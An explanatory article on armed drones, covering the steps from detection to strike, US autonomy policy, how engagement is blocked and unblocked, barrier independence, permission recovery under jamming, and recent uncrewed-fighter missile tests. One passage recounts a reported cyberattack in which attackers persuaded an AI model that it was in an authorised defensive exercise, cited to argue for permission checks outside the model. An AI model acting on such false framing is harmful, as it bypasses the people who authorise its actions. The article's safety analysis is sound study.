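# Armed drones with target engagement disabled, and what changes when they are allowed to fire

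## How a drone gets from sensing a target to firing at it

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. People fly it from the ground over a radio or satellite link, software flies it, or the two share the work. Many drones carry only a camera. Others carry bombs or missiles, and some small ones are themselves the warhead and explode on impact. A wide range of drones in between can find a target and follow it for hours but cannot attack it. Some of these carry no weapon. On others, a switch, a circuit or software blocks the weapon, or all the equipment works but the crew has no permission to use it. Engagement is the military word for attacking a target with a weapon, so all of these drones have engagement disabled.

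A drone that can only watch may need just one small change before it can kill, such as a ground crew hanging a missile under its wing, a technician changing a setting, or a commander issuing an order. Governments, manufacturers and campaigners argue about who may make such a change, what checks should come first, and whether outsiders could tell that it had happened.

Much of the vocabulary in that argument is American. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from November 2012, and its current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive, a period that ended in early September. On 16 September, Military Times still cited the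 2023 directive as the rule in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), so the 2023 definitions are the ones to use for now.

### Seven steps from camera to impact

Seven things have to happen before a drone's missile hits a moving truck: detection, tracking, identification, selection, approval, release and guidance.

Detection means that something on the road stands out in the camera picture because it is moving or warmer than its surroundings. Tracking means keeping the camera on that object round bends, through traffic and past trees. Identification means judging what the object is, which can be done more or less specifically: a vehicle, a truck, an army truck, the truck that left a certain depot this morning. The aircraft's software can do much of this work. On the ground, a sensor operator, who controls the camera, watches the same picture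 and corrects the software, while a pilot keeps the aircraft where the camera can see the object.

Selecting a target is a separate step from tracking. The camera may be following twenty vehicles, and a person or software must choose which one to attack. A commander with firing authority, the right to approve an attack, then decides whether it may go ahead under the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and against whom its people may use force. The crew can be certain they have the right truck and still lack approval, for instance because it has stopped beside a market.

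Release is the moment when the missile leaves the aircraft on command. It requires release consent, which is a command from an authorised person, and every interlock must be cleared. Interlocks are physical, electrical or software barriers that prevent release until a stated condition is met. Guidance then directs the missile until impact. Some missiles home in on the truck by themselves, and others need an operator to steer them or hold a laser spot on the truck. A small drone that is itself the warhead has no separate release, and the order to dive takes its place.

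*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike as involving a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Hitting one target with one small drone takes between three and six people.

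### Capability, permission and authority

Arguments about armed drones often go wrong because "this drone can fire" may mean that the machine is capable of firing, that its settings allow it to, or that somebody's orders permit it.

A drone's capability is what it is able to do, which depends on how far its camera sees, whether its software can tell a truck from a bus, and whether it carries a missile. Permission is what its wiring and software currently allow. A drone's permission state is the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input, and it can change in flight while the hardware stays the same. The Pentagon's directive contains a similar concept, the "operating state", and a "state transition matrix" that describes how a system can move from one operating state to another.

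Authority is the right to order the attack, and only people hold it. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a designated succession of individuals, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. By these definitions, a system is not part of the chain of command, however controllable it is.

If a commander approves an attack on the truck but the missile's interlock is closed, the missile cannot be fired. If the commander has refused but the interlock is open, the missile will still launch when the crew gives the command, so only training and discipline prevent an attack. A drone may also have software that can pick out trucks unaided while its owners keep that function switched off. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the online law and policy forum Just Security, gives an example: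 the American company Anduril's Altius drones could reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still choose whether to engage or abort.

### One truck, four configurations

The same aircraft, with the same camera, can follow the truck in four configurations.

| Step | (a) No weapon fitted | (b) Missile fitted, release blocked | (c) Release enabled, a person approves each shot | (d) Release enabled, software selects inside a set area and time |
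|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Camera and software pick up the truck | As in (a) | As in (a) | As in (a) |
| Track | Software holds the camera on the truck; the crew corrects it | As in (a) | As in (a) | Software holds the camera on the truck; the crew may be watching or out of contact |
| Identify | Software suggests what the object is; the crew judges | As in (a) | As in (a) | Software matches the truck to a stored target profile |
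| Select | The crew can pick the truck only for some other weapon | As in (a), or for practice | An operator picks this truck | Software picks this truck |
| Approve | A commander can approve an attack only by another weapon | As in (a); approval alone does not open the interlock | A commander approves this shot | A commander approved the area, the period and the kind of target beforehand |
| Release | There is nothing to release | The interlock holds the missile even if the crew presses the button | The crew gives release consent and the missile leaves | Software triggers release under consent that a person gave at the start |
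| Guide | None | None | The missile homes in, or an operator guides it | The missile homes in |

The first three rows are nearly the same for all four aircraft. Someone who saw only the video feed could not tell which one had produced it.

With no weapon fitted, the drone cannot hurt the driver itself, but its crew can pass the truck's position to an artillery battery or another aircraft that can. CSIS recommends that the United States build software to make such hand-overs routine, so that, for example, an Army reconnaissance drone could cue a Navy munition that is closer to the target.

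If a drone carries a missile but its release is blocked, as in (b), the truck is about as safe as it would be with an unarmed drone. The difference is how quickly the drone could be made able to fire. To arm the empty drone, somebody must land it, bring a missile and attach it. To enable the blocked one, somebody only has to lift the block, which could be a mechanical job on the ground or a command over the link, depending on how the engineers built it. Until then, the risk that this drone strikes the wrong person is close to nil. A force that wants to win a war will not usually give up firing to keep the risk that low. The Department of Defense also rejects this approach, stating in its definition of failure that keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

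Configuration (c) is what most people picture when they think of a remotely piloted armed drone. A person picks the truck and a person approves the shot. The value of that approval depends on what the person giving it knows and how long they have to decide. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation, and that in Ukraine AI has cut decisions from hours to minutes. Her testimony is not a measurement of how often operators approve bad shots. But the table cannot show the problem she describes, because the entry under "Approve" is the same whether the commander has studied the truck for an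 hour or for four seconds.

Configuration (c) also depends on the radio link. If jamming or a hill cuts the connection, nobody can approve an attack, and the drone itself may be lost. CSIS describes most of the drones now common in Ukraine as scrap once they lose contact with the operator. The main practical attraction of (d) is that the drone needs no further contact after a commander has set an area and a period, say a ten-kilometre stretch of the road for forty minutes, and described what counts as a target. However, nobody approves the attack on a particular truck, because nobody knew about that truck when the commander gave approval.

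Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a *New York Times* investigation of a reported strike that resembles (d). On 6 July 2026, Russian operators directed a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and onboard software apparently chose the object to hit, believed to be propane tanks. Three civilians died. The software's role is inferred from recovered wreckage, including a small computer and what looked like visual-recognition software, rather than from a record of the flight.

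Being armed, being able to fire and being autonomous are therefore separate properties. The drone in (b) is armed but cannot fire, while the one in (c) is armed and can fire but is not an autonomous weapon. A drone can also be autonomous without being armed. If an owner loaded the truck-picking software from (d) into the unarmed drone in (a), it would choose trucks but could only film them. The Pentagon's directive would not apply to that drone because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous".

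### The three classes in US policy

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

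The drone in (c) is semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for much stricter rules, also gives remotely operated armed drones as its example of semi-autonomous weapons. The drone in (d) is autonomous, even with its limits on area and time. The directive requires such limits on all these weapons, and a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. If a crew member watches the drone in (d) over a working link and can call it off, it becomes operator-supervised. The drone in (a) falls outside the scheme. The drone in (b) is harder to classify because it is armed, but the sensible reading is that its class depends on how it would work if somebody lifted the block.

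Newspapers and academics more often speak of a human "in the loop", meaning that the weapon cannot attack until a person acts, or "on the loop", meaning that it will attack unless a person stops it. Just Security roughly matches the first to the semi-autonomous class and the second to the operator-supervised one. Outlook India points out that the loop terms are not agreed legal categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

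One mismatch is at the trigger. The Pentagon's definition lets a semi-autonomous weapon use software to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in at the end, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets are selected. So after an operator marked the truck, a drone could wait a minute for a clear view, fire at it by itself and still be semi-autonomous. The drone in (c), with a person approving each shot, is under tighter control than its class requires.

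The class also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The crew relies on tactics to ensure that only the selected truck is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. If a second truck has pulled up alongside, the missile may hit that one instead.

US policy does not require a person to authorise every engagement, though many people believe it does. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that it did, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". That exchange was about the 2012 policy, but the 2023 version does not add such a requirement either. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking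 Defense, 2023). Most autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, do need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

The semi-autonomous class is defined by what a weapon "is intended" to do, and the autonomous class by what it "can" do. A drone whose software can select trucks, but whose owners use it only in configuration (c), seems to fit both. Just Security reports that such weapons exist and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense partly addresses this problem by requiring senior approval for weapons that have both modes and forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its approved class without new approval. These rules restrict people but do not change the drone's software.

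The other unclear part of the definition is the "specific target group". An operator may select a group instead of a single target, but it must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general type, such as a particular model of tank. In the road example, selecting "those four trucks now leaving the depot" would keep the drone semi-autonomous, while selecting "any truck of that model on this road" would make it autonomous. The definition is harder to apply when a group breaks up. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one, or who would answer for a mistake. The same problem would arise with the trucks, which can scatter faster than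 tanks.

Target selection can happen off the aircraft. A program at headquarters could combine feeds from many sensors, choose a truck to attack and direct the nearest drone to it. CSIS argues that people still read the Pentagon's definition as covering only the aircraft, and wants the updated directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets, wherever it runs. Under CSIS's reading, examining the drone would no longer be enough to classify the weapon. An aircraft in configuration (c) whose crew approved shots by hand would change class once a program on the ground began choosing the trucks and sending the release command in the crew's place, even if the aircraft itself stayed the same.

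## How engagement is disabled, and how firing is enabled step by step

The drone in configuration (b) carried a missile under its wing as it followed the truck but could not fire it. Builders and operators can prevent or limit firing by leaving the missile off, loading a dummy, putting a safing device on a live missile, cutting the electrical path to it, withholding release consent, running a software mode that has no engage function, or confining firing to a set place and time. An armed drone on a mission usually has several of these blocks in place at once. They differ in who can lift them, how long lifting them takes, and whether anyone outside the unit would notice.

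The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) includes the ranking safety engineers use for protections of this kind. The guide sets out general rules for designing, buying and operating military robots. Designs that remove the hazard rank highest, followed by design changes that reduce it, engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. Leaving the missile off removes the hazard, an interlock is an engineered safety device, and a commander's refusal to approve the shot is a procedure, which puts it in the lowest group.

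### Seven ways to block the shot

The simplest case is an aircraft that carries no weapon. How quickly it can be armed depends on whether it has a mounting, meaning a rack and the wiring that carries commands to a missile. With a mounting, a trained ground crew can load a missile between flights, within hours if the missiles are already at the base. Without one, engineers have to adapt the airframe, add wiring and control software, and check that the aircraft still flies properly, which is more likely to take months. An outsider can spot an empty rack under a wing in a good photograph, but a crew could load a missile after the next landing.

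An inert weapon has the shape and weight of a real one but no explosive. Crews train with it, and testers use it to learn how the aircraft handles the load. A ground crew can replace it with a live missile about as quickly as they could load an empty rack, if they are allowed to take one from storage. Painted bands can help an outsider tell live weapons from inert ones. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) describes a missile in a US Air Force photograph as probably live because it had a yellow band, which marks an explosive warhead, and a brown one, which marks fuel. The picture was too poor to show which version of the missile it was. A government that wanted to mislead observers could also leave the bands off.

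A safing device is a physical part that, while in place, keeps a weapon from arming or firing. A familiar example is a pin with a bright streamer that ground crew pull out before take-off. Nobody can remove or replace the pin in flight, so a missile that takes off with its pin in stays blocked until landing, whatever the commander decides. The Department of Defense advises crews to load and energise weapons as late as possible, which shortens the time people spend near a weapon that could go off. It also wants designs that let ground staff see that a weapon is safe after landing, for example when a missile has failed to leave its rack. Someone near the runway might notice the streamer, but it probably would not be visible in satellite images.

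An electrical interlock keeps power away from the release mechanism until a stated condition holds. The department reasons that a short circuit cannot launch a missile if no power reaches the launch system. Depending on the condition, the remote crew may be able to clear the interlock within seconds, or ground staff may have to do it while the aircraft is parked. The aircraft looks the same from the outside either way. The crew should know more than an outside observer, because the department wants the operator's display to show the weapon's status. The department also tells operators to treat the aircraft as unsafe until they verify that it is safe.

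If the only block is withheld release consent, an authorised person can end it as fast as they can decide and act, and an outsider will learn of it only when the missile leaves. The department's examples of consent include the launch of the drone itself, which "can be considered a checkpoint and thus authorization to engage/fire". The block then ends at take-off, perhaps hours before the drone meets the truck.

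A software mode without an engage function is harder to classify, because the function may be missing or only switched off. The department gives the example of a training mode that disables the messages between the controls and the weapon, so that a practice command never reaches the weapon. If the function is there but off, an operator with the right permissions may be able to restore it in seconds. Engineers sometimes design systems to allow this. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Fornoff, 2018), a US Army presentation on revising the safety rules, describes "flexible autonomy", which lets people give a system more autonomy as they come to trust it, and take it away again, without reprogramming. If the function is missing, programmers must write and test it, which could take months, though installing it afterwards may take minutes. The Pentagon's earlier rulebook, the *Unmanned Systems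 Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), already included a warning that new software could reach an unmanned system in the field over a military network or the internet.

Disabling a function has its own risks, whether the function stays in the system or is removed. The 2021 guide cites the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself 40 seconds into its flight in 1996. The fault came from a module that engineers had carried over from the Ariane 4. It only aligned the guidance system on the launch pad and had no purpose in flight. In another Department of Defense example, engineers remove a drone's remote-control function and accidentally remove the check on all its incoming messages, so a corrupted message gets through and the drone fails. In 2007 the department wanted safety-critical software to contain only "required and intended functionality", which would count against leaving an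 unused engage function on board. The corresponding 2021 precept instead calls for a partition between safety software and the rest.

Where that partition runs matters more when an AI model does part of the work. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argued in a June 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the check on permission should sit outside the model, at the point of action. His evidence is a cyberattack, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attackers convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Somebody who can deceive the model can also deceive any safeguard that relies on its judgement. Oktenli also wants the system to pause before a grave action and abort if authority has not arrived in time. The attack would then stop if the commander did not respond, unlike in a system that acts unless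 somebody objects.

Finally, a geographic or time limit blocks weapon release outside boundaries that an operator has set, which the software checks against the aircraft's position and clock. Anyone allowed to edit the boundaries can lift the block in seconds or minutes. The block can also lift without anyone acting at that moment, when the drone enters the permitted area or the permitted period begins. It may not work correctly if the boundaries or the position fix are wrong. The 2021 guide includes the case of a vehicle that used the wrong no-fire area and fired into its own structure.

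| Block | Who can lift it | How long the work takes | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon, mounting present | Ground crew | Up to a few hours | An empty rack, if the rack is on the outside |
| No weapon, no mounting | Engineers and test crews | Months | The absence of a rack |
| Inert weapon | Ground crew with access to live weapons | Up to a few hours | Coloured bands, in a sharp photograph |
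| Safing device on the weapon | Ground crew, with the aircraft parked | Minutes; impossible in flight | Perhaps a streamer, close up and before take-off |
| Electrical interlock | Remote crew or ground staff, depending on the design | Seconds to hours | Nothing |
| Withheld release consent | An authorised person | Seconds, once they have decided | Nothing until the weapon leaves |
| Engage function switched off | An operator with the right permissions | Seconds to minutes | Nothing |
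| Engage function missing | Programmers and testers | Months to write, perhaps minutes to install | Nothing |
| Limit of place or time | Whoever sets the limits, or nobody if the drone flies into the permitted area | Seconds to minutes | Nothing |

The times are estimates based on what each job involves. They exclude weapon safety boards and legal reviews, which can take far longer than the work itself. The blocks that are easiest to see from outside are generally also the slowest to undo, so a state that wants to reassure its neighbours would do better to leave off the weapon mounts than to promise a software setting.

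### What the US precepts ask before a weapon leaves

The central American precept on firing, in its 2007 wording, is that it "shall require" at least two independent, validated messages, in the right order, from an authorised entity, each resulting from a separate action. The two may not both come from the aircraft. The 2021 text describes them as a command to arm and a command to fire. In the road example, the operator first arms the missile and then separately orders it to fire. A fire command with no arm command before it should have no effect, so one slip of the hand or one corrupted message is not enough to launch. The department also wants each weapon to respond only to commands that carry its own identifier, so that an order meant for one drone does not fire another drone's missile.

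One operator can satisfy the rule by acting twice. The rule does not strictly require a person at the moment of firing, because in 2007 the department defined an authorised entity as an operator or a "control element", and its 2021 term, "control entity", covers software that a human commander has authorised. A program on the ground that sent both messages would meet the rule.

A separate precept allows weapons release with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria, such as a place or a time, that an operator has set or verified beforehand. The Department of Defense adds that it prefers human control of the decision. Elsewhere in the guide, it writes that AI cannot control the systems that release a weapon and should not control engaging and firing either. These passages are consistent if the consenting software is simple and predictable. The guide uses the term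 "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where an operator or verifiable software reviews what the rest of the system plans to do and either lets it proceed or stops it. An AI program could then propose the truck as a target, and a much simpler program could check that the truck is inside the approved area and period before release. Whether that check counts as human judgement is a policy question that engineers cannot settle.

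None of this is binding by itself. The 2007 guide uses "shall" in the two-message rule, but according to a note under its tables, the word reflects the safety community's level of concern and the document is only a guide. At the time, reviewers compared the precepts with more than 115 existing policies, standards and other documents. They found no departmental or service policy that contained the two-message rule or the precepts on isolating power from weapons and preventing uncommanded release. By 2021 the wording had softened to "should". A programme may depart from a precept if its managers record an engineering reason and the official who accepts the risk approves. Munitions and release equipment do have mandatory design standards, and the services' safety organisations check compliance.

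The 2021 guide defines a safe state in two ways. The glossary describes a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities, while the main text describes one that poses an acceptable risk for the situation. The main text adds that "weapons armed" is unsafe in storage but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The difference matters when a drone unexpectedly loses its radio link, because the department wants it to change to a safe state after a set time. Under the glossary definition that would have to mean disabling its weapons, but under the main text it could mean carrying on with an approved attack. The precept on target selection partly resolves this ambiguity. A drone that has lost its link should not select and engage targets that no human operator has selected beforehand, and any approval from an operator should expire after a time that suits the mission.

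### Why independence matters more than the number of barriers

The department wants at least two independent safety features on an armed unmanned system, each able to prevent weapon release on its own. The protection depends mostly on the features being independent.

Suppose that a drone has two barriers, and that each fails once in 10,000 demands, a demand being any occasion on which the barrier has to hold. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a shared power supply, a shared piece of code or a technician who follows the wrong checklist twice. Engineers often write the chance of a double failure as

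βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the chance that one barrier fails and β is the share of failures that hit both. With p at 1/10,000 and β at 1%, the first part comes to one in a million and the second to just under one in 100 million. The total is about one in a million, a hundred times worse than the independent case.

For a fleet of 500 drones that each face ten demands a day, that is the difference between one accidental release in about 55 years and one in about 200 days.

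Engineers can also use the formula to decide what to improve. If they make each barrier ten times more reliable and leave the shared causes at 1%, the chance that both fail drops only to about one in 10 million, while independent barriers would have reached one in 10 billion. If they add a third barrier exposed to the same shared causes, the chance that all three fail stays near one in a million. Cutting the shared causes from 1% to 0.1%, with the original two barriers, gives about one in 9 million, which is nearly as good as making both barriers ten times more reliable.

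Shared causes are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the barriers. The 2021 guide describes a research aircraft whose flight control computer crashed on the ground the day before a planned flight. Two parts of the software had used the same memory, and unimportant data had overwritten safety-critical data. To guard against such failures, the department wants designers to keep safety data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before use, run safety checks separately from unpredictable software, and consider a separate command path for the abort function. It also notes that a person aboard a crewed aircraft would catch some failures that an unmanned design has to handle by itself.

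This calculation leaves out deliberate action and barriers that stay closed when they should open. When an authorised operator clears both barriers, nothing has failed, and an intruder who gains control will look for a single way to defeat both. If each barrier wrongly blocks a proper command once in 1,000 times, two barriers block about two wanted shots in 1,000 and five block about five. Armed forces accept some blocked shots, but these are a reason to limit the number of barriers.

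### Permission that shrinks and returns in flight

The blocks described so far mostly stay as people set them. Software can also narrow a drone's permission state during flight as its information gets worse, and widen it again later. Narrowing is easier to get right. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli concentrated on widening it again.

He imagines a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target, operating within limits that a commander has approved. The radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys spoil the camera picture. The software correctly withdraws permission to engage. Then a single clean position update arrives, or the link briefly returns. If the rule for restoring permission is just the reverse of the rule for withdrawing it, full permission returns immediately, based on one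 good reading after a long run of bad ones.

An enemy who can jam the signals can exploit this by interfering in pulses to influence when the weapon may act. Even without an enemy, a drone whose readings hover around a threshold will switch back and forth between being allowed to fire and not, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid the same problem by using two temperatures, say heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler does not start and stop every few seconds. The gap between the two is called hysteresis.

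Under Oktenli's rule, permission shrinks at once when a required condition fails and returns only on lasting evidence. The evidence can be good data that persists long enough, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or a combination of these. He proposes four steps for applying the rule.

1. For each kind of action, from navigating and tracking to recommending an attack and carrying one out, the designers list what must be true before the drone may do it.
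2. They specify separately how permission contracts and how it recovers.
3. They tie any recovered permission to the evidence behind it. If the target track, the navigation fix or the software version changes before the shot, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery itself. They jam and deceive the system in pulses, plot what it is allowed to do from moment to moment, and look for permission that comes back too soon.

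He wants the waiting time to vary by weapon, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs permission back sooner than a munition circling near civilians. He also wants the recovery rules settled before a weapon enters service so that legal reviewers can examine them, since nobody can review them at the speed at which they will operate.

The proposal fills a gap in the safety precepts. The 2021 guide covers at length what a drone should do when it loses its link, but it offers little more than one example of what should happen when the link returns. In that example, a drone receives a command to fire just before contact breaks. If communications come back, the department writes, the drone and its weapons should "default to the planned or expected state". The guide does not describe the evidence a drone would need before it could fire again.

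The obvious objection to withdrawing a weapon's permission to fire whenever its signals degrade is that an enemy will jam all the time to stay safe. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking the weapon's sensing, navigation and communications, and that leaving it with full permission does not defeat the jamming but only lets the weapon fire with less reliable information about its target. He would have planners decide before the mission what a degraded drone may still do. It could lose permission to engage but still be allowed to navigate, hold a track, relay data or go to a designated area. Some kinds of target could stay eligible if several independent onboard sensors agree, while others would need outside confirmation.

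The reply is sound, but part of the objection stands, because a jammed drone will hold its fire against at least some targets. The slow return of permission may also make the jammer's work easier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a drone needs 30 seconds of clean signal before it may engage, and an enemy interferes for two seconds in every 25. Under a rule with instant recovery, the drone has permission for 23 of every 25 seconds, including the moment just after each pulse, when its information is worst. Under Oktenli's rule it never has permission, although the enemy transmits only 8% of the time. He points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. His rule stops the enemy from influencing when the weapon fires, but leaves a fairly easy way to stop it firing at all. That trade-off seems worthwhile near civilians.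 It may not be for a weapon that defends a ship or a base, which is presumably why Oktenli leaves the waiting time to each mission. He reports no trial of the scheme, so it is unknown how many targets a drone would miss because of it.

### How the YFQ-44A came to fire

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is a public example of blocks on engagement being lifted one at a time. The aircraft are uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones, extend their reach and take on riskier tasks. The first phase has two designs: the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril, which also makes the Altius drones, and the YFQ-42A from General Atomics. The Fury first flew on 31 October 2025. According to The Aviationist, Anduril said it flew semi-autonomously from the start, with nobody steering it remotely.

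The Fury first flew with weapons, all of them inert, in early 2026. In February the Air Force announced that these flights had begun and published a photograph of a Fury with an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile under its wing. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the flights were meant to collect data on how the aircraft handled. The missile could not have exploded, even if the software or the crew's commands had gone wrong.

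Next the testers checked the path that a release command travels. They tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. It was sensible to do this before live missiles were fitted, when an error in the command path could be fatal.

On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a Fury had fired an AIM-120 at a "digital target" in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, on the sequence. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software took in a target track, a running record of a target's position and heading. An operator then instructed the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired. Shushnar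 described the test as a strike beyond line of sight. It was the first live air-to-air missile shot by any American aircraft of this kind.

The Air Force maintains that a person keeps the last block throughout. It said in its announcement that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon is reserved for a human operator. In the same announcement, however, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical major weapons programmes, said the tests showed that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot names the target and the software handles the steps that follow. Anduril describes the July shot this way, and it matches configuration (c), or the looser semi-autonomous case in which software times a shot at a target that a person has chosen. But the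 announcement doesn't define "parameters", which could also mean an area, a period and a type of target. An aircraft that fired under those parameters would be the drone in configuration (d), even if its owners insisted that a human had decided.

The July shot is limited evidence of what the aircraft can do. The digital target existed only as data, so the missile had nothing to hit. Other countries had already fired at physical targets. Trevithick notes that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two missiles, one of them at a physical target drone, and that later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 that successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone. According to Anduril, the software in the July test also received the track ready-made, so the shot is not evidence that the aircraft can find a target or tell an enemy from an airliner. Neither the Air Force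 nor Anduril mentioned jamming, a broken link or a command that the aircraft had to refuse.

A successful shot shows that the barriers opened when an operator wanted them open, but it shows almost nothing about whether they hold when nobody has given the command. As a rule of thumb in statistics, if a barrier holds every time in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a failure rate of one in 10,000, testers would need around 30,000 trials without a failure, and most of those would have to come from simulation and bench tests. The Air Force may well have run many such tests, but it has published no numbers.

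The Air Force announced production orders for both aircraft in June, a month before the Fury fired its missile. The orders came months ahead of schedule because, the service said, both designs had already met demanding mission requirements. It plans to field about 1,000 such aircraft in several phases, with the first due before the end of the decade.

In the autumn, the YFQ-42A, which General Atomics calls Vengeance, also fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported on 30 November that the firing came after the same progression from inert carriage through checks of the data link and the operators' commands. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*, adds that the target was again digital. The Vengeance fired from an internal bay, which helps to keep the aircraft hard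 to detect on radar, whereas the Fury can carry its missiles only under its wings, where a photographer can see the coloured bands. With the Vengeance's bay doors shut, a photograph would not show whether the bay held a live missile, an inert one or nothing.

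## Why governments buy drones that cannot fire, and how some armed them later

The US Air Force ordered the Fury and the Vengeance as fighters, so everyone involved expected live missiles to follow the inert ones. Many other drones entered service without a commitment to arm them. The American Predator flew for six and a half years before it fired a missile. Germany signed a lease in 2018 for drones that could carry missiles, agreed to use them only for unarmed reconnaissance, and decided in 2022 to arm them.

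### Why a buyer leaves the weapon off

A drone that can watch the same place for a day is useful even without a weapon. When General Ronald Fogleman became the US Air Force's chief of staff in October 1994, the service was retiring its last RF-4 reconnaissance jets, and some Pentagon officials thought satellites could replace them. Fogleman disagreed, and he took up the Predator, then a slow experimental drone lighter than a small car, to help fill the gap, according to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle 2011), a history of the aircraft's early years.

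Germany's Heron TP, a larger Israeli-made drone, also started with a job that needed only sensors. In April 2025 it flew its first mission for the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, over the Baltic Sea, where somebody had damaged data cables. According to March-Anzeiger's *Deutsche Heron-Drohne hat über Ostsee ersten Einsatz* (2025), the aim was to deter saboteurs and protect undersea infrastructure, and NATO commanders received the results in real time.

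Manufacturers like to keep other uses open. Thomas Cassidy, then president of General Atomics' aircraft business, which makes the Predator, told Whittle that the company had considered from the start everything that ordinary aeroplanes do, including carrying weapons. The Predator's wings therefore had hardpoints, which are mounting points that could each carry up to 100 pounds (45 kg). The company could sell the same airframe to customers who wanted a camera and to those who wanted something else.

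Buying drones that are ready to be armed can also suit a government that has not decided whether to arm them. Suppose, with invented figures, that strengthened wings and weapon wiring add €20 million to the price of a fleet, and that fitting them after delivery would cost €200 million. Paying for them at the start makes sense if the chance of arming the fleet is above 10%. A government can therefore honestly say it has no plan to arm its drones and still pay for the ability to do so. Its opponents can fairly reply that the purchase shows it has not ruled out arming them.

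In other cases, the buyer wants weapons but cannot get them because its parliament will not fund them, its contract excludes them, or the seller's government will not license the sale.

### What export rules measure

The main international rules on selling large drones come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987. It now has 35 members and aims to slow the spread of missiles and other uncrewed vehicles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

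Members sort their exports into two categories, described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Governments are supposed to answer requests for these with "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the intended use, and to make exceptions only rarely. Category II includes complete drones that can fly at least 300 km but carry less than 500 kg, and governments have more freedom to approve them.

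A drone's category does not depend on whether it is armed. A drone that can carry 800 kg for 1,500 km is in Category I even if it only ever carries cameras, because a later owner could replace them with a more dangerous payload. If it can carry only 150 kg over the same distance, it is in Category II, even when armed with two live missiles. This makes sense if the aim is to stop the delivery of nuclear warheads, but it does not protect people on the ground from light armed drones.

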